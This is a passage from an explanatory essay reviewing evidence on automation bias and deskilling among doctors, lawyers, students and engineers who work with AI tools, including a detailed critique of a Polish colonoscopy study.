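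Experiments also need to measure whether people use the AI's good advice. If researchers scored only how often doctors avoided following wrong advice, a doctor who ignored the AI completely would get a perfect score. Doctors do seem to leave good advice unused. In a trial of 50 doctors that Sánchez reviews, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on difficult cases and those without it scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little.

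### Errors the AI fails to flag

In all these experiments the AI gave a wrong answer. The double refund is a different problem, because the AI tool didn't comment on that function.

Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of this kind of error. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI markings. When working alone, the typical reader found 71 percent of the cancers the AI had missed, compared with 39 percent when using the AI. The study is small, and the researchers deliberately chose images with many AI errors. But it compares aided with unaided work, which the other mammography experiment does not, and the fall in detection is large.

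Two older studies suggest how detection might drop, though neither found that it did. *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people search an image less thoroughly when they know that a computer will check it afterwards. In the study, 52 people with no expertise in reading mammograms looked for clusters of tiny calcium specks, a possible sign of cancer, in 100 artificial images. When participants knew the computer's marks would appear after their own search, they covered less of each image by eye than when no marks were coming, but they found the clusters the computer left unmarked about as often.

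Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, found a similar pattern in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Ten novices and 11 experienced staff wore eye-tracking glasses and watched 29 short video clips twice, three weeks apart. On one viewing, computer-aided detection (CADe) software drew boxes around suspected polyps, which are growths on the bowel lining. With the boxes, participants' eyes travelled about 6 percent less far overall, and about 11 percent less far in clips that had no polyp. Participants also mistook normal tissue for a polyp in a median of six clips with the boxes and four without. They found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps either way.

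With 16 of 17 polyps found, there was almost no room to improve and little sign of what would happen with harder polyps. The software, a version from March 2020, didn't make participants faster either. It detected a polyp in a median of 1.2 seconds, while participants took about 2.9 seconds with it and 3.0 without. Troya and colleagues suggest that the changes in gaze point to a risk of deskilling, but their data don't show this, since they recorded the shorter eye movements while the software was running. Participants may have been waiting for a box to appear, and may still search as widely as before when they know that none will.

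The British readers may have lost so much more because an AI tends to miss the cancers that are hardest to see, and a slightly less thorough search could matter most for those. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* offers some support. Its human readers, who read the scans after an AI had, missed cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings, and the AI had also missed it in 32 of those. They may have relied on the AI, or the same cancers may be difficult for both, and we can't tell which from the counts. In the other 13 readings, the AI had marked the cancer correctly and the human dismissed it.

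The order of work could also matter. Du-Crow's participants had to search before they saw any marks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared that order with showing the marks straight away. People who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. In a third arrangement, people saw the marks only if they asked for them, and few did.

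If the same holds for code, the engineer should read each change before opening the AI tool's comments, so that the comments don't influence where she looks, as they did for the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment. Reviews would take longer this way, and a company that bought the tool to speed them up may not accept that.

### Whether expertise protects

The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong, but they did more than twice as well as the beginners. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a sharper contrast in a smaller study, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI. When inexperienced readers examined scans on which the AI raised a false alarm, they rated them as unremarkable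 in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

Thirty readings per group is a very small sample, and a reader who ignored the software would also have stayed at 19. But a much larger experiment, led by Orson Xu, had similar results. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), a summary from Columbia DBMI, describes how nearly 800 people assessed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. Among lay people, the explanations raised accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when it was wrong. Primary care doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong. Medical students, who had seen few patients, deferred to wrong advice more than the doctors did. Doctors were less resistant to wrong advice if they saw the AI's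 answer before forming their own.

Other experiments found no such protection. Both the novices and the experienced staff in the colonoscopy study reported more false polyps when the software was on. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave doctors a task that lay people had already failed. For the first of two experiments, they recruited doctors on Prolific and kept 105, who averaged 13 years' experience. An AI had supposedly sorted 60 imaginary patients by whether they were likely to respond to a new drug. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient, then immediately saw whether that patient recovered.

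The AI's labels were worthless, since in both categories 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The doctors still trusted the labels and struggled to learn from the results they saw. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, and the doctors failed to notice that too. Anonymous internet users had made the same mistake in an earlier version, which did not present the labels as the work of an AI.

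Vinas and colleagues invented both the disease and the drug so that nobody could draw on prior knowledge, which probably explains why their doctors did no better than lay people. In Orson Xu's account of the skin study, an expert can check an AI's explanation against what she already knows, whereas a less experienced person treats the explanation as part of the evidence. The doctors' thirteen years in general practice gave them nothing to check against because the disease was invented. On this reading, expertise protects people only to the extent that it gives them an answer of their own, so the engineer may spot a bad refund function and still accept an agent's wrong claim about a database she has never used.

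If knowledge is what lets people resist wrong advice, then people who lose it over years of AI use, or never acquire it, should be easier to mislead, and deskilling would make automation bias worse. But all of these studies compare different people at one point in time. The experienced radiologists also differ from the beginners in age, training and having stayed in the profession. None of the experiments followed radiologists over time to see whether they became easier to mislead as they practised less.

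### Rare errors

In most of these experiments, the AI is wrong far more often than almost any useful AI system would be. The share of cases with wrong advice was 24 percent in the mammography experiment, 50 percent for the doctors in Pakistan who received altered advice, and 20 to 35 percent in Spitzer's. Researchers have little choice, because a short experiment needs frequent errors to test whether participants catch them. In a 30-case experiment with 20 percent wrong advice, each participant sees six errors. If the AI were wrong once in 500 cases, a participant would have about a 6 percent chance of seeing even one error, and would need about 3,000 cases to see six.

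The engineer approves 20 changes a day. If one in 500 contains a serious bug, one reaches her about every five weeks.

People miss a high proportion of targets that appear only rarely, an established finding that Kunar describes as the low-prevalence effect. A likely reason is that people who keep finding nothing end each search a little sooner and need stronger evidence before they report anything. Targets are also normally rare in the settings that matter. In a large Swedish screening trial, which Sánchez reviews, standard reading found 5 cancers per 1,000 women. By contrast, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used one cancer case for every healthy one to study how such a high proportion affects radiologists.

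Frequent errors may also make participants wary. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, warned people that computer marks on mammograms could be wrong. A mild statement had no effect, but a stronger warning made people rely less on wrong marks, including when cancers were rarer. Seeing an AI make an obvious mistake in every fifth case also serves as a warning, which the engineer would almost never get from her agent. But such warnings don't always work, since Vinas's doctors saw contradictory evidence throughout and did not become suspicious.

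Because errors are rarer at work than in experiments, participants probably catch a larger share of them than they would at work, which makes people look like better overseers than they are. But the experiments also greatly exaggerate how many errors get through in total, because they contain so many more. The shares of missed errors in the table are invented to illustrate this.

| | Experiment, AI wrong in 20% of cases | Workplace, AI wrong once in 500 cases |
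|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 cases | 200 | 2 |
| Share of errors missed | 33% | 70% |
| Errors that get through per 1,000 cases | 66 | 1.4 |

The reviewer in the right-hand column is much worse at catching errors, but far fewer errors reach the customer. Whether 1.4 per 1,000 is acceptable depends on how much harm each error does. That rate might be acceptable for double refunds but not for undetected cancers.

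Other features of the experiments could offset the first bias. Researchers may plant errors that are more misleading than those a real system makes, and participants know that no patient will suffer if they are careless. Most of the evidence on rarity concerns rare cancers, where the AI is only an adviser, and some of it comes from beginners. In *The message matters*, a half-hour experiment on low-prevalence search, participants qualified by judging 70 percent of 20 practice images correctly. Applying this evidence to professionals watching for an AI's rare mistakes requires an inference, although a small one for the engineer, because the rare bug she is looking for is the agent's mistake.

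Because serious bugs are rare, her employer also can't easily find out how good she is at catching them. About 3,000 changes would contain six serious bugs, and she would need 150 working days to review that many. If she caught three, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent, and the company would know about the three she missed only if someone else had found them.

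## Studies that follow people for weeks, months or years

Liu and colleagues tested each person in a single session, so they could not tell whether the drop they measured lasts or grows with further use. Longer studies can answer both questions if researchers test people without AI more than once, but few have done so.

### Fading, levelling off and accumulating

In a hypothetical example, two groups of engineers start with the same ability. One group has a single session with an AI every working day, and the other never uses AI. After the first session, the AI group scores 0.19 standard deviations lower on a test without AI, as in the second fraction experiment. The gap after another 200 working days, roughly a year, depends on how long the loss lasts and whether repeated sessions add to it.

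It might fade once the AI is gone. If it halves every three hours, then

gap = 0.19 × (1/2)^(h/3)

where h is the number of hours since the session ended. A day later less than 0.001 is left, so each session starts afresh.

The loss might instead last but level off. If each session costs half as much as the one before, then after n sessions

gap = 0.38 × (1 − (1/2)^n)

The first session causes a loss of 0.19, the second adds 0.095, and the total never passes 0.38. This could happen if the AI takes over one part of the work, such as arithmetic, and the loss stops growing once people are out of practice at that part.

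Or the loss might accumulate, with every session costing the same and nothing coming back:

gap = 0.19 × n

Multiplying a d by the number of sessions gives no sensible forecast. In the second fraction experiment, a gap of 6 percentage points came to 0.19 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was about 32 points. Over 200 sessions, the multiplication gives a gap of 38 standard deviations, but the controls' average of 77 percent was only about 2.4 standard deviations above zero.

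Accumulation is believable only if, as in the earlier five-year example, most of the first drop is temporary. Suppose 0.188 of it fades within hours, as in the first equation, and 0.002 is permanent. Immediately after session n,

gap = 0.188 + 0.002 × n

The table compares the patterns. All its figures except the starting 0.19 are illustrative.

| Pattern | After session 1 | After session 200 | 200 sessions, then a month without AI | 1,000 sessions, then a month without AI |
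|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fades | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Levels off | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Accumulates in full | 0.19 | 38 | 38 | 190 |
| Accumulates slowly | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 2.00 |

A single-session experiment measures only the first column, where every row is the same. Even a year-long study could mislead, because after 200 sessions and a month's break, a loss that has levelled off (0.38) is almost the same size as one that is still growing (0.40). A study the size of the second fraction experiment, which had 585 people and a margin of error of about 0.17 either way, could not reliably detect the difference. Four years later, the growing loss would be five times the other. Researchers therefore need to test people after different amounts of use, as well as after a break.

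More elaborate mathematical models still need data. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, model reasoning ability, accumulated knowledge and machine capability as quantities that influence one another. Depending on the values they assume, human ability in the model can decline smoothly, lose its stable level or rise and fall in cycles. They describe irreversible decline caused by AI as "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question".

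### Forgetting without practice

Psychologists were measuring skill loss long before chatbots existed. They typically train people on a task, then test them again after a period without practice, called the retention interval.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles of this kind. The average loss was 0.01 standard deviations (d) immediately after training and 1.4 after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after that long a break did worse than about 92 percent of the group had done at the end of training.

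So people can lose a great deal of skill through disuse, but they lose it slowly. This fits the earlier conclusion that most of the drop in Liu's experiments came from something other than forgetting, such as missed practice or reduced effort.

The average also combines results from very different tasks. Arthur and colleagues found that people retained physical skills better than cognitive ones, and did better on tasks that depend on speed than on tasks that depend on accuracy. Checking a refund function is a cognitive task that depends on accuracy, so on both counts the engineer's skill is the kind people retain less well.

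How well people retain a skill also depends on how thoroughly they learned it. Arthur and colleagues discuss overlearning, which means continuing to practise a task after you can already do it correctly. This helps people retain the skill. A trainee who has only just passed a course has had little of this extra practice and may forget quickly, whereas the engineer had years of it before the agent arrived. A loss of 1.4 in people who have recently finished training is therefore a poor forecast for her, and probably too pessimistic. It may be a better guide to her younger colleague, who has dealt with slow servers only once, in a training exercise.

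A bigger difference between these studies and AI oversight is that the people studied had stopped doing the task altogether. Arthur and colleagues reviewed this kind of non-use, and pilots were tested after months without flying. The engineer, however, still reads code every day. That may keep her in practice, or her case may be close to non-use if, as Macnamara and colleagues fear, the AI now does the thinking. Measurements of non-use can't show which is right, so researchers have to follow people who keep working with the AI.

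### Students who practise with AI for longer

The best-known experiment of this kind took place in a Turkish high school. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly a thousand students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with an AI tutor designed to give hints, or without AI. They all then took an exam without AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), the ordinary chatbot raised grades on the practice problems by 48 percent and lowered grades on the exam by 17 percent. The tutor also raised practice grades, but its users did no worse on the exam than students who had practised without AI.

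This result is more relevant to education than Liu's, because the students were learning material from their own curriculum. It adds less about how long the effect lasts. The experiment ran over four 90-minute sessions, but each exam came at the end of the session in which students had practised. The 17 percent gap was therefore measured soon after practice, as in the fraction experiments. It was also a gap in learning new material, and nobody tested whether the students had lost mathematics they already knew.

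A gap in learning can last for weeks. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 review of such experiments, describes one by Barcaui with 120 participants. On a surprise test 45 days later, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied by traditional means. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, by contrast, students allowed to use AI were still 5 points ahead after a week. Both differences outlasted the session, which suggests that what people learn or fail to learn with AI persists much as other learning does. Neither experiment shows that the gap would have grown with more sessions.

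A study can also span months without involving much AI. Jolakoski and colleagues summarise an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, who followed 54 adults over four months. The participants wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions, so those who had AI used it for no more than an hour in total. Those participants were worse at quoting their own essays immediately afterwards. Only 18 people volunteered for a further session, in which the conditions were switched, and they may differ from those who didn't.

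### Twelve weeks of chess

Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani gave people AI help for longer and checked on them afterwards. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, describes 216 chess club members who trained at home for 12 weeks. They had at least a year's experience, and about half were 18 or younger. They played against a chess program set to their own level, and the training app gave everyone automatic tips at critical moments. One randomly chosen group could also ask the app for help at any time, including for the best move.

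Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that players with only the automatic tips improved by 64 percent, while those who could also ask for help improved by 30 percent. The difference had not faded when the researchers tested the players again several weeks after the training ended. This is evidence that it was not caused by a passing mood or by annoyance at losing the help.

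Players in both groups got better at chess, but those who could ask for the best move learned less than they might have. That is a failure to acquire skill, although the researchers have described it as evidence about skill loss, and their article for INSEAD Knowledge mentions "long-term human skill atrophy". Both groups had AI tips throughout, so the experiment can't show whether either would have done better with no AI. The Wharton article doesn't report how many players dropped out, or whether more did so in one group.

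The players' growing use of help is more worrying than their scores. They asked for it sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking to see the best move every three or four moves. Highly skilled players also came to ask more often. In interviews, players said they knew this would harm their learning. Liu and colleagues had suggested that AI use might reinforce itself, and these players' use did increase over three months. If people hand over a growing share of the work, they will practise less and less, even if each request for help does no more harm than the last.

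More exposure to machines sometimes helps chess players improve, as when they play against a computer and have to find their own moves. Yao cites research by Gaessler and Piezunka that found training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players.

### Two years with an AI tutor

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a much longer experiment in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The schools already gave struggling students daily remedial maths sessions. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which provides questions and hints but not answers. The other grades kept their usual lessons, which often included practice software without a conversational AI. The experiment covered the 2024–25 and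 2025–26 school years.

Students assigned to the AI programme learned slightly more than the others. Their scores on the district's regular maths test rose by about 0.06 standard deviations more per school year. The estimate was 0.02 for the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 for the second, but the difference between the two years could be due to chance.

Dropout is less of a concern here than in most long studies. About one in six results was missing because a student lacked a test score from the start or end of term, but the share was nearly the same in both groups. Oreopoulos and Low also kept students in the analysis after they had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. Excluding these students would have removed those the programme had helped most, the same kind of mistake as the uneven exclusions in the first fraction experiment.

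The loss predicted by the inference did not appear over the two years, but the students relied on AI for only a small part of that time. A student who took part in all five terms that the researchers analysed would have logged about 25 hours on the practice platform, less than the engineer's working week, and most of those hours did not involve the tutor. Almost every student tried the tutor at least once, but the typical student messaged it in only 17 percent of the exercises in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

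The gains were also about the size that Khan Academy produces without AI, so the tutor may have contributed nothing. The experiment is good evidence that schools can offer this kind of tutor without harming students' maths. It can't show what happens to people who hand over most of their work for years, because students mostly ignored the tutor and it wouldn't do their work for them.

Oreopoulos and Low tested whether the first year's gain survived the summer. When the students returned, those who had been in the programme were ahead by 0.005 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.06. Since the first year's gain was only 0.02, the result is consistent with the gain lasting in full or vanishing completely. Researchers can study how long an effect lasts only if it is reasonably large, so an effect as small as the one in the second fraction experiment would be hard to follow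 up.

### Professionals after three months

The most relevant long study for the engineer is one of patent lawyers, because they were already trained and their final test resembled part of her job. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on this experiment by the economist David Autor and six Google researchers. They followed 133 lawyers at 11 American firms for three months and randomly gave some of them an AI drafting assistant. Independent lawyers scored the work without knowing who had the assistant. With AI, draft quality was 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90.

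At the end, everyone had to review a patent draft without AI. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter on AI and work, reports that, contrary to the inference, the lawyers who had used AI did better than those who hadn't, by 0.32 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.45 among senior lawyers. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, and Yao adds that more of those who had used AI scored either well or poorly, compared with juniors who had worked without it. Autor and his colleagues think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

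The senior lawyers may have improved because the assistant gave them more to review. A lawyer who used to write every paragraph now reads the assistant's paragraphs and looks for errors, which is close to what the final test required. If so, working with AI may give lawyers practice in finding errors but not in drafting. The final test measured unaided review, so good results on it don't rule out a decline in unaided drafting.

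The evidence is weaker than the headline numbers make it look. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the study. If lawyers who felt that the assistant was making them worse were more likely to quit, the results would make its effects look better than they were. A Korean summary of the study, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports that only 24 juniors took the unaided test, 7 of them from the group that had worked without the assistant. With groups of 17 and 7, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the study could have missed a large gain or loss among the juniors. Google also paid for the experiment and supplied the tool.

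Autor nonetheless sees a danger for juniors. "Young professionals need to beware of the illusion of competence," he told Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). The juniors' drafts written with AI improved more than the seniors' did, but there was no sign in the unaided test that juniors were catching up on average.

Outages sometimes create an accidental withdrawal test in workplaces that use AI. Yao describes a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of a call centre whose AI assistant occasionally went down. During these outages, workers who had been using the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They may have learned good answers from it, although some of the improvement could come from having spent longer in the job. Answering customers quickly is also very different from finding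 faults accurately.

Neither study supports the idea that a few months of AI use makes trained workers worse at working without it. But both could easily miss a slow loss. In the illustration above, the slowly accumulating pattern leaves a permanent gap of about 0.12 after 60 working days. An experiment with 91 lawyers could not detect a gap that small, particularly if other benefits of the AI hid it.

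### Seven years of programming contests

Yao's own study covers a longer period than any of these experiments, but he could not assign anyone to use AI. He followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Since he couldn't see who used AI, he looked for signs of it in their practice records. People who let an AI write their code should solve more problems on the first attempt and spend less time on quick rounds of debugging.

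Among ordinary users, those whose practice showed this pattern more strongly after ChatGPT's release gained fewer rating points. A difference of one standard deviation was associated with a gain about 18 points smaller, or 6 percent of the average gain. The association was smaller among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI, and it could be due to chance. Among recent entrants who reached the main university contest, those whose practice moved towards the pattern tended to have somewhat higher team scores there.

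Yao suggests that AI can either replace practice or support it, and that contests without AI select for people who use it as support. That is plausible, but his data allow other explanations. Someone may solve a problem on the first attempt because they are skilled or because they picked an easy one. Codeforces doesn't supervise its contests, so some of the ratings may reflect AI help during the contest. Even if AI caused the whole difference, these users were still improving, only more slowly. The study offers a clue about how years of AI use affect learners, but very little evidence on whether experts lose what they know.

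### What people say about their own skills

Surveys and interviews are easier to repeat than skill tests, and they can reveal changes that a test would miss. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and academic staff at a German university three times over six months. In the first survey, 11 of 21 people said they used AI daily, compared with 22 of 23 in the last. People also became less confident that they could prove an AI's answer correct on hard problems.

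In another of their results, accuracy fell from 95 percent on the easiest of four maths problems to 81, 67 and finally 48 percent on the hardest. These figures compare problems of different difficulty, so they aren't evidence that skill declined over the six months. Participants could also use ChatGPT on the problems, so their answers don't measure unaided performance. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, with some people leaving and others joining, so a shift in the average may simply mean that different people answered. The researchers had no comparison group and ran no statistical tests, and they call the results exploratory.

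Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, spent a year with staff who plan radiation treatment for cancer patients. A hospital group had introduced an AI system that proposes a radiation dose for each part of the body, and clinicians then review and adjust the proposal. The researchers worked with 42 people, including 15 radiation oncologists and 8 administrators. They held 24 interviews, 5 workshops and 52 sessions in which people were asked to think aloud as they worked.

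With the system, planning became 15 percent faster, the plans improved by the usual measures, and staff said they felt more confident. After a few months, some of them began to worry. One experienced specialist said "My intuition is rusting" and admitted to approving plans too quickly. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that the clinicians' manual skills "atrophied".

The interviews are valuable because they come from experts in a real hospital, where mistakes can't be undone. They also show how people experience the change from month to month, which no ten-minute experiment can do. But showing deskilling requires a record of earlier ability, and the specialist's feeling that she is rusty doesn't measure her skill, past or present. She may have lost some of it, or only the habit of using it, in which case a morning of planning by hand might bring it back. Approving plans too quickly could equally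 come from low effort or from trust in the machine.

Other things influence what people report. Many of these clinicians saw AI as a threat to their profession before the study began, which gave them a reason to notice and mention any sign of decline. The researchers also added a display partway through that showed which colleagues had made which decisions and why, so the clinicians did not use the same system all year. The same group of staff had also reported rising confidence a few months earlier. Their reports of confidence and of rustiness can both be accurate only if they concern different things, such as the quality of the finished plan and the ability to make one alone.

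Self-reports can also err in the other direction. On the hardest problem in Hümmer's survey, people's belief that their solutions were correct exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. Professionals who misjudge their answers that badly may misjudge their skills just as badly, so a survey with no reports of skill loss wouldn't rule it out. People do sometimes judge AI's effects correctly, though. The chess players knew that asking for the best move was bad for them, and Contractor and Reyes's students estimated their gains fairly well.

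A hospital could check the specialist's intuition directly by disguising cases she planned before the AI arrived, mixing in some flawed plans and asking her to work through them without the system. It could then compare the results with her old plans and with those of a colleague who never used it. Repeating this every year would begin to show whether a loss has levelled off or is still growing. Some of what the staff described needs attention whatever the result. One of them said of the system's proposals, "I've no idea why the AI suggested it, but I accept it anyway." Someone who does that isn't checking the AI, even if she could still plan the treatment herself.

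## Colonoscopy before, during and after AI assistance

The best clinical evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy. The doctor, called an endoscopist, pushes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly draws it back while searching the lining on a screen. Endoscopists usually remove any polyps they see and send them to a laboratory. Some polyps are adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and removing them in time prevents that. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* cites a study in which people who had had a colonoscopy in the previous ten years had a 77 percent lower risk of bowel cancer than people who had not, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

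Like the engineer, the endoscopist searches through mostly sound material for the occasional fault. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a single colonoscopy misses about 26 percent of adenomas and 9 percent of advanced ones, which are larger or look more abnormal under a microscope. Some of the missed adenomas never come into view, for instance because they sit behind a fold. Others appear on the screen but the endoscopist doesn't recognise them, and the boxes that CADe software draws can only help with these.

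Hospitals can't wait years to find out which patients develop cancer, so they track each endoscopist's adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. ADR is a surrogate outcome, an easily measured substitute for cancer cases and deaths. It is a fairly good one, because patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after the examination or to die of it. International guidelines set a minimum ADR of 25 percent.

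An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate (ADR) depends on her patients as well as her skill. Suppose 40 percent of her patients have an adenoma and she detects an adenoma in 70 percent of those patients. Her ADR is then 28 percent. If she starts detecting adenomas in only 56 percent of the patients who have them, her ADR drops to 22.4 percent. It also drops to 22.4 percent if she still detects adenomas in 70 percent of the patients who have them, but only 32 percent of her next patients do. Nobody knows how many adenomas she missed, so the ADR alone can't show whether her skill or her patients changed.

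### A fall in unaided detection in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported a drop of almost exactly this size in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, describes their study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced CADe in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, examinations were randomly assigned by date to take place with or without the software. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after.

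The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience. They found an adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4 percent) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds ratio was 0.69 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), so a fall this large would be unusual by chance.

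If AI use caused the fall, it is much more worrying than the results on fractions, because these were experts doing their own job on real patients, and the skill was finding abnormalities. The study would then be evidence that the results from volunteers extend to trained professionals, and that the effects on doing work extend to checking it. But the researchers did not randomise when each centre started using AI. They compared one autumn with the following winter, and other things changed between the two.

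### Other explanations for the fall

Budzyń and colleagues left the AI-assisted examinations out of their main comparison, but The ASCO Post gives the result in *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. In the three months after AI was introduced, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 186 of 734 AI-assisted examinations, or 25.3 percent, compared with 28.4 percent when they had worked without AI in the autumn.

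Detection seems to have dropped after the introduction of AI, both with the software on and with it off. If the only problem had been that endoscopists did worse with it off, examinations with it on should have matched or beaten the earlier ADR of 28.4 percent, since most randomised trials have found that CADe raises the ADR. Their ADR was 25.3 percent, a difference that could by itself be due to chance. But the 1,382 examinations after the introduction had a combined ADR of 24.0 percent, and that drop is harder to attribute to chance (the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.6 to 8.3 points). So whatever went wrong that winter probably affected most examinations, with or without AI.

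Fewer adenomas among the patients or more hurried examinations would have this effect. Skill loss could too, if endoscopists who have grown used to the software's boxes move the camera less carefully, because the software can't mark a polyp that never appears on the screen. The AI-assisted rate therefore doesn't rule out an effect of AI on the endoscopists, but it makes a general cause more plausible than if only the unaided rate had dropped.

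The low rate also affects how trials of CADe should be interpreted. The software seems to have added 3 points compared with unaided examinations in the same months, but endoscopists using it still had a rate 3 points lower than in unaided examinations in the autumn. Yuichi Mori, the senior author, told The ASCO Post that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because using it had already weakened the endoscopists in the comparison group. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether those endoscopists had been using AI in each trial.

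Workload is one possible general cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, raised it in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the three months before AI was introduced to 1,382 in the three months after, or from 42 to 73 per endoscopist. A tired or hurried endoscopist may search less carefully whether the software is on or off. In the same piece, Allan Tucker of Brunel University noted that the endoscopy department went through major changes midway through the study.

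Budzyń and colleagues did not report withdrawal time, the minutes an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera. If it had dropped from nine minutes to seven, hurrying would be a likely explanation for the lower detection rate, although endoscopists might also hurry because they had come to rely on the software.

The patients also changed, but the known changes don't explain the fall. The share of women dropped from 62 to 55 percent. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so this should have raised the ADR. That probably partly explains why the adjusted odds ratio (0.69) shows a slightly larger drop than the unadjusted one (0.73). The reasons for the examinations were broadly similar in both periods.

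But researchers can adjust only for what they have recorded, and differences between patients can matter a great deal. In Norwegian data, endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56 percent of patients having a check-up after an earlier polyp or cancer, compared with 30 percent of patients examined because of symptoms. If 10 more in every 100 patients had come because of symptoms, and 10 fewer for a check-up, the overall rate would have dropped by almost 3 points with no change in anyone's skill. Producing the whole 6-point fall would take a shift of more than 20 in 100, and Budzyń and colleagues would have noticed such a big change in the reasons for examination. A smaller, unrecorded change in the patients could still account for part of the fall. Zhou adds that the paper doesn't make clear whether every patient in the later unaided group had been randomly assigned to it.

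The missed adenomas may also have been mostly minor ones. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination was 0.062 before the introduction of AI and 0.063 after it, and endoscopists found cancer in 6 patients before and 8 after. This is only mildly reassuring, because advanced adenomas are rare. The margin of error on the difference was 0.03 either way, about half the rate itself, so endoscopists could have been missing many more advanced adenomas without the study detecting it.

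Even if AI was responsible, three months seems too short for people with decades of practice to forget how to spot a polyp. Osmani suggested that they might have changed their habits instead, and the study's figures support him. After AI was introduced, 47 percent of the examinations in the study were still done without it, so the average endoscopist did about 34 unaided examinations in those three months. In the research on forgetting, even people who had stopped doing a task altogether lost their skill slowly.

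In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter named after the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the results more favourably. They think endoscopists who can rely on the software may spend less effort watching each frame for polyps and more on exposing the whole lining or judging which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and write that the Polish study shows it is already happening. The study can't show that, because the researchers counted adenomas and did not record what the endoscopists paid attention to. If endoscopists had become better at exposing the lining, one would also expect a higher detection rate with the software on.

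In a reply printed beside the letter by van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real. They agree with another group of correspondents that any loss could be greater for sessile serrated lesions, which their ADR did not count. These flat growths can also lead to cancer and are harder to see.

### After the software was taken away

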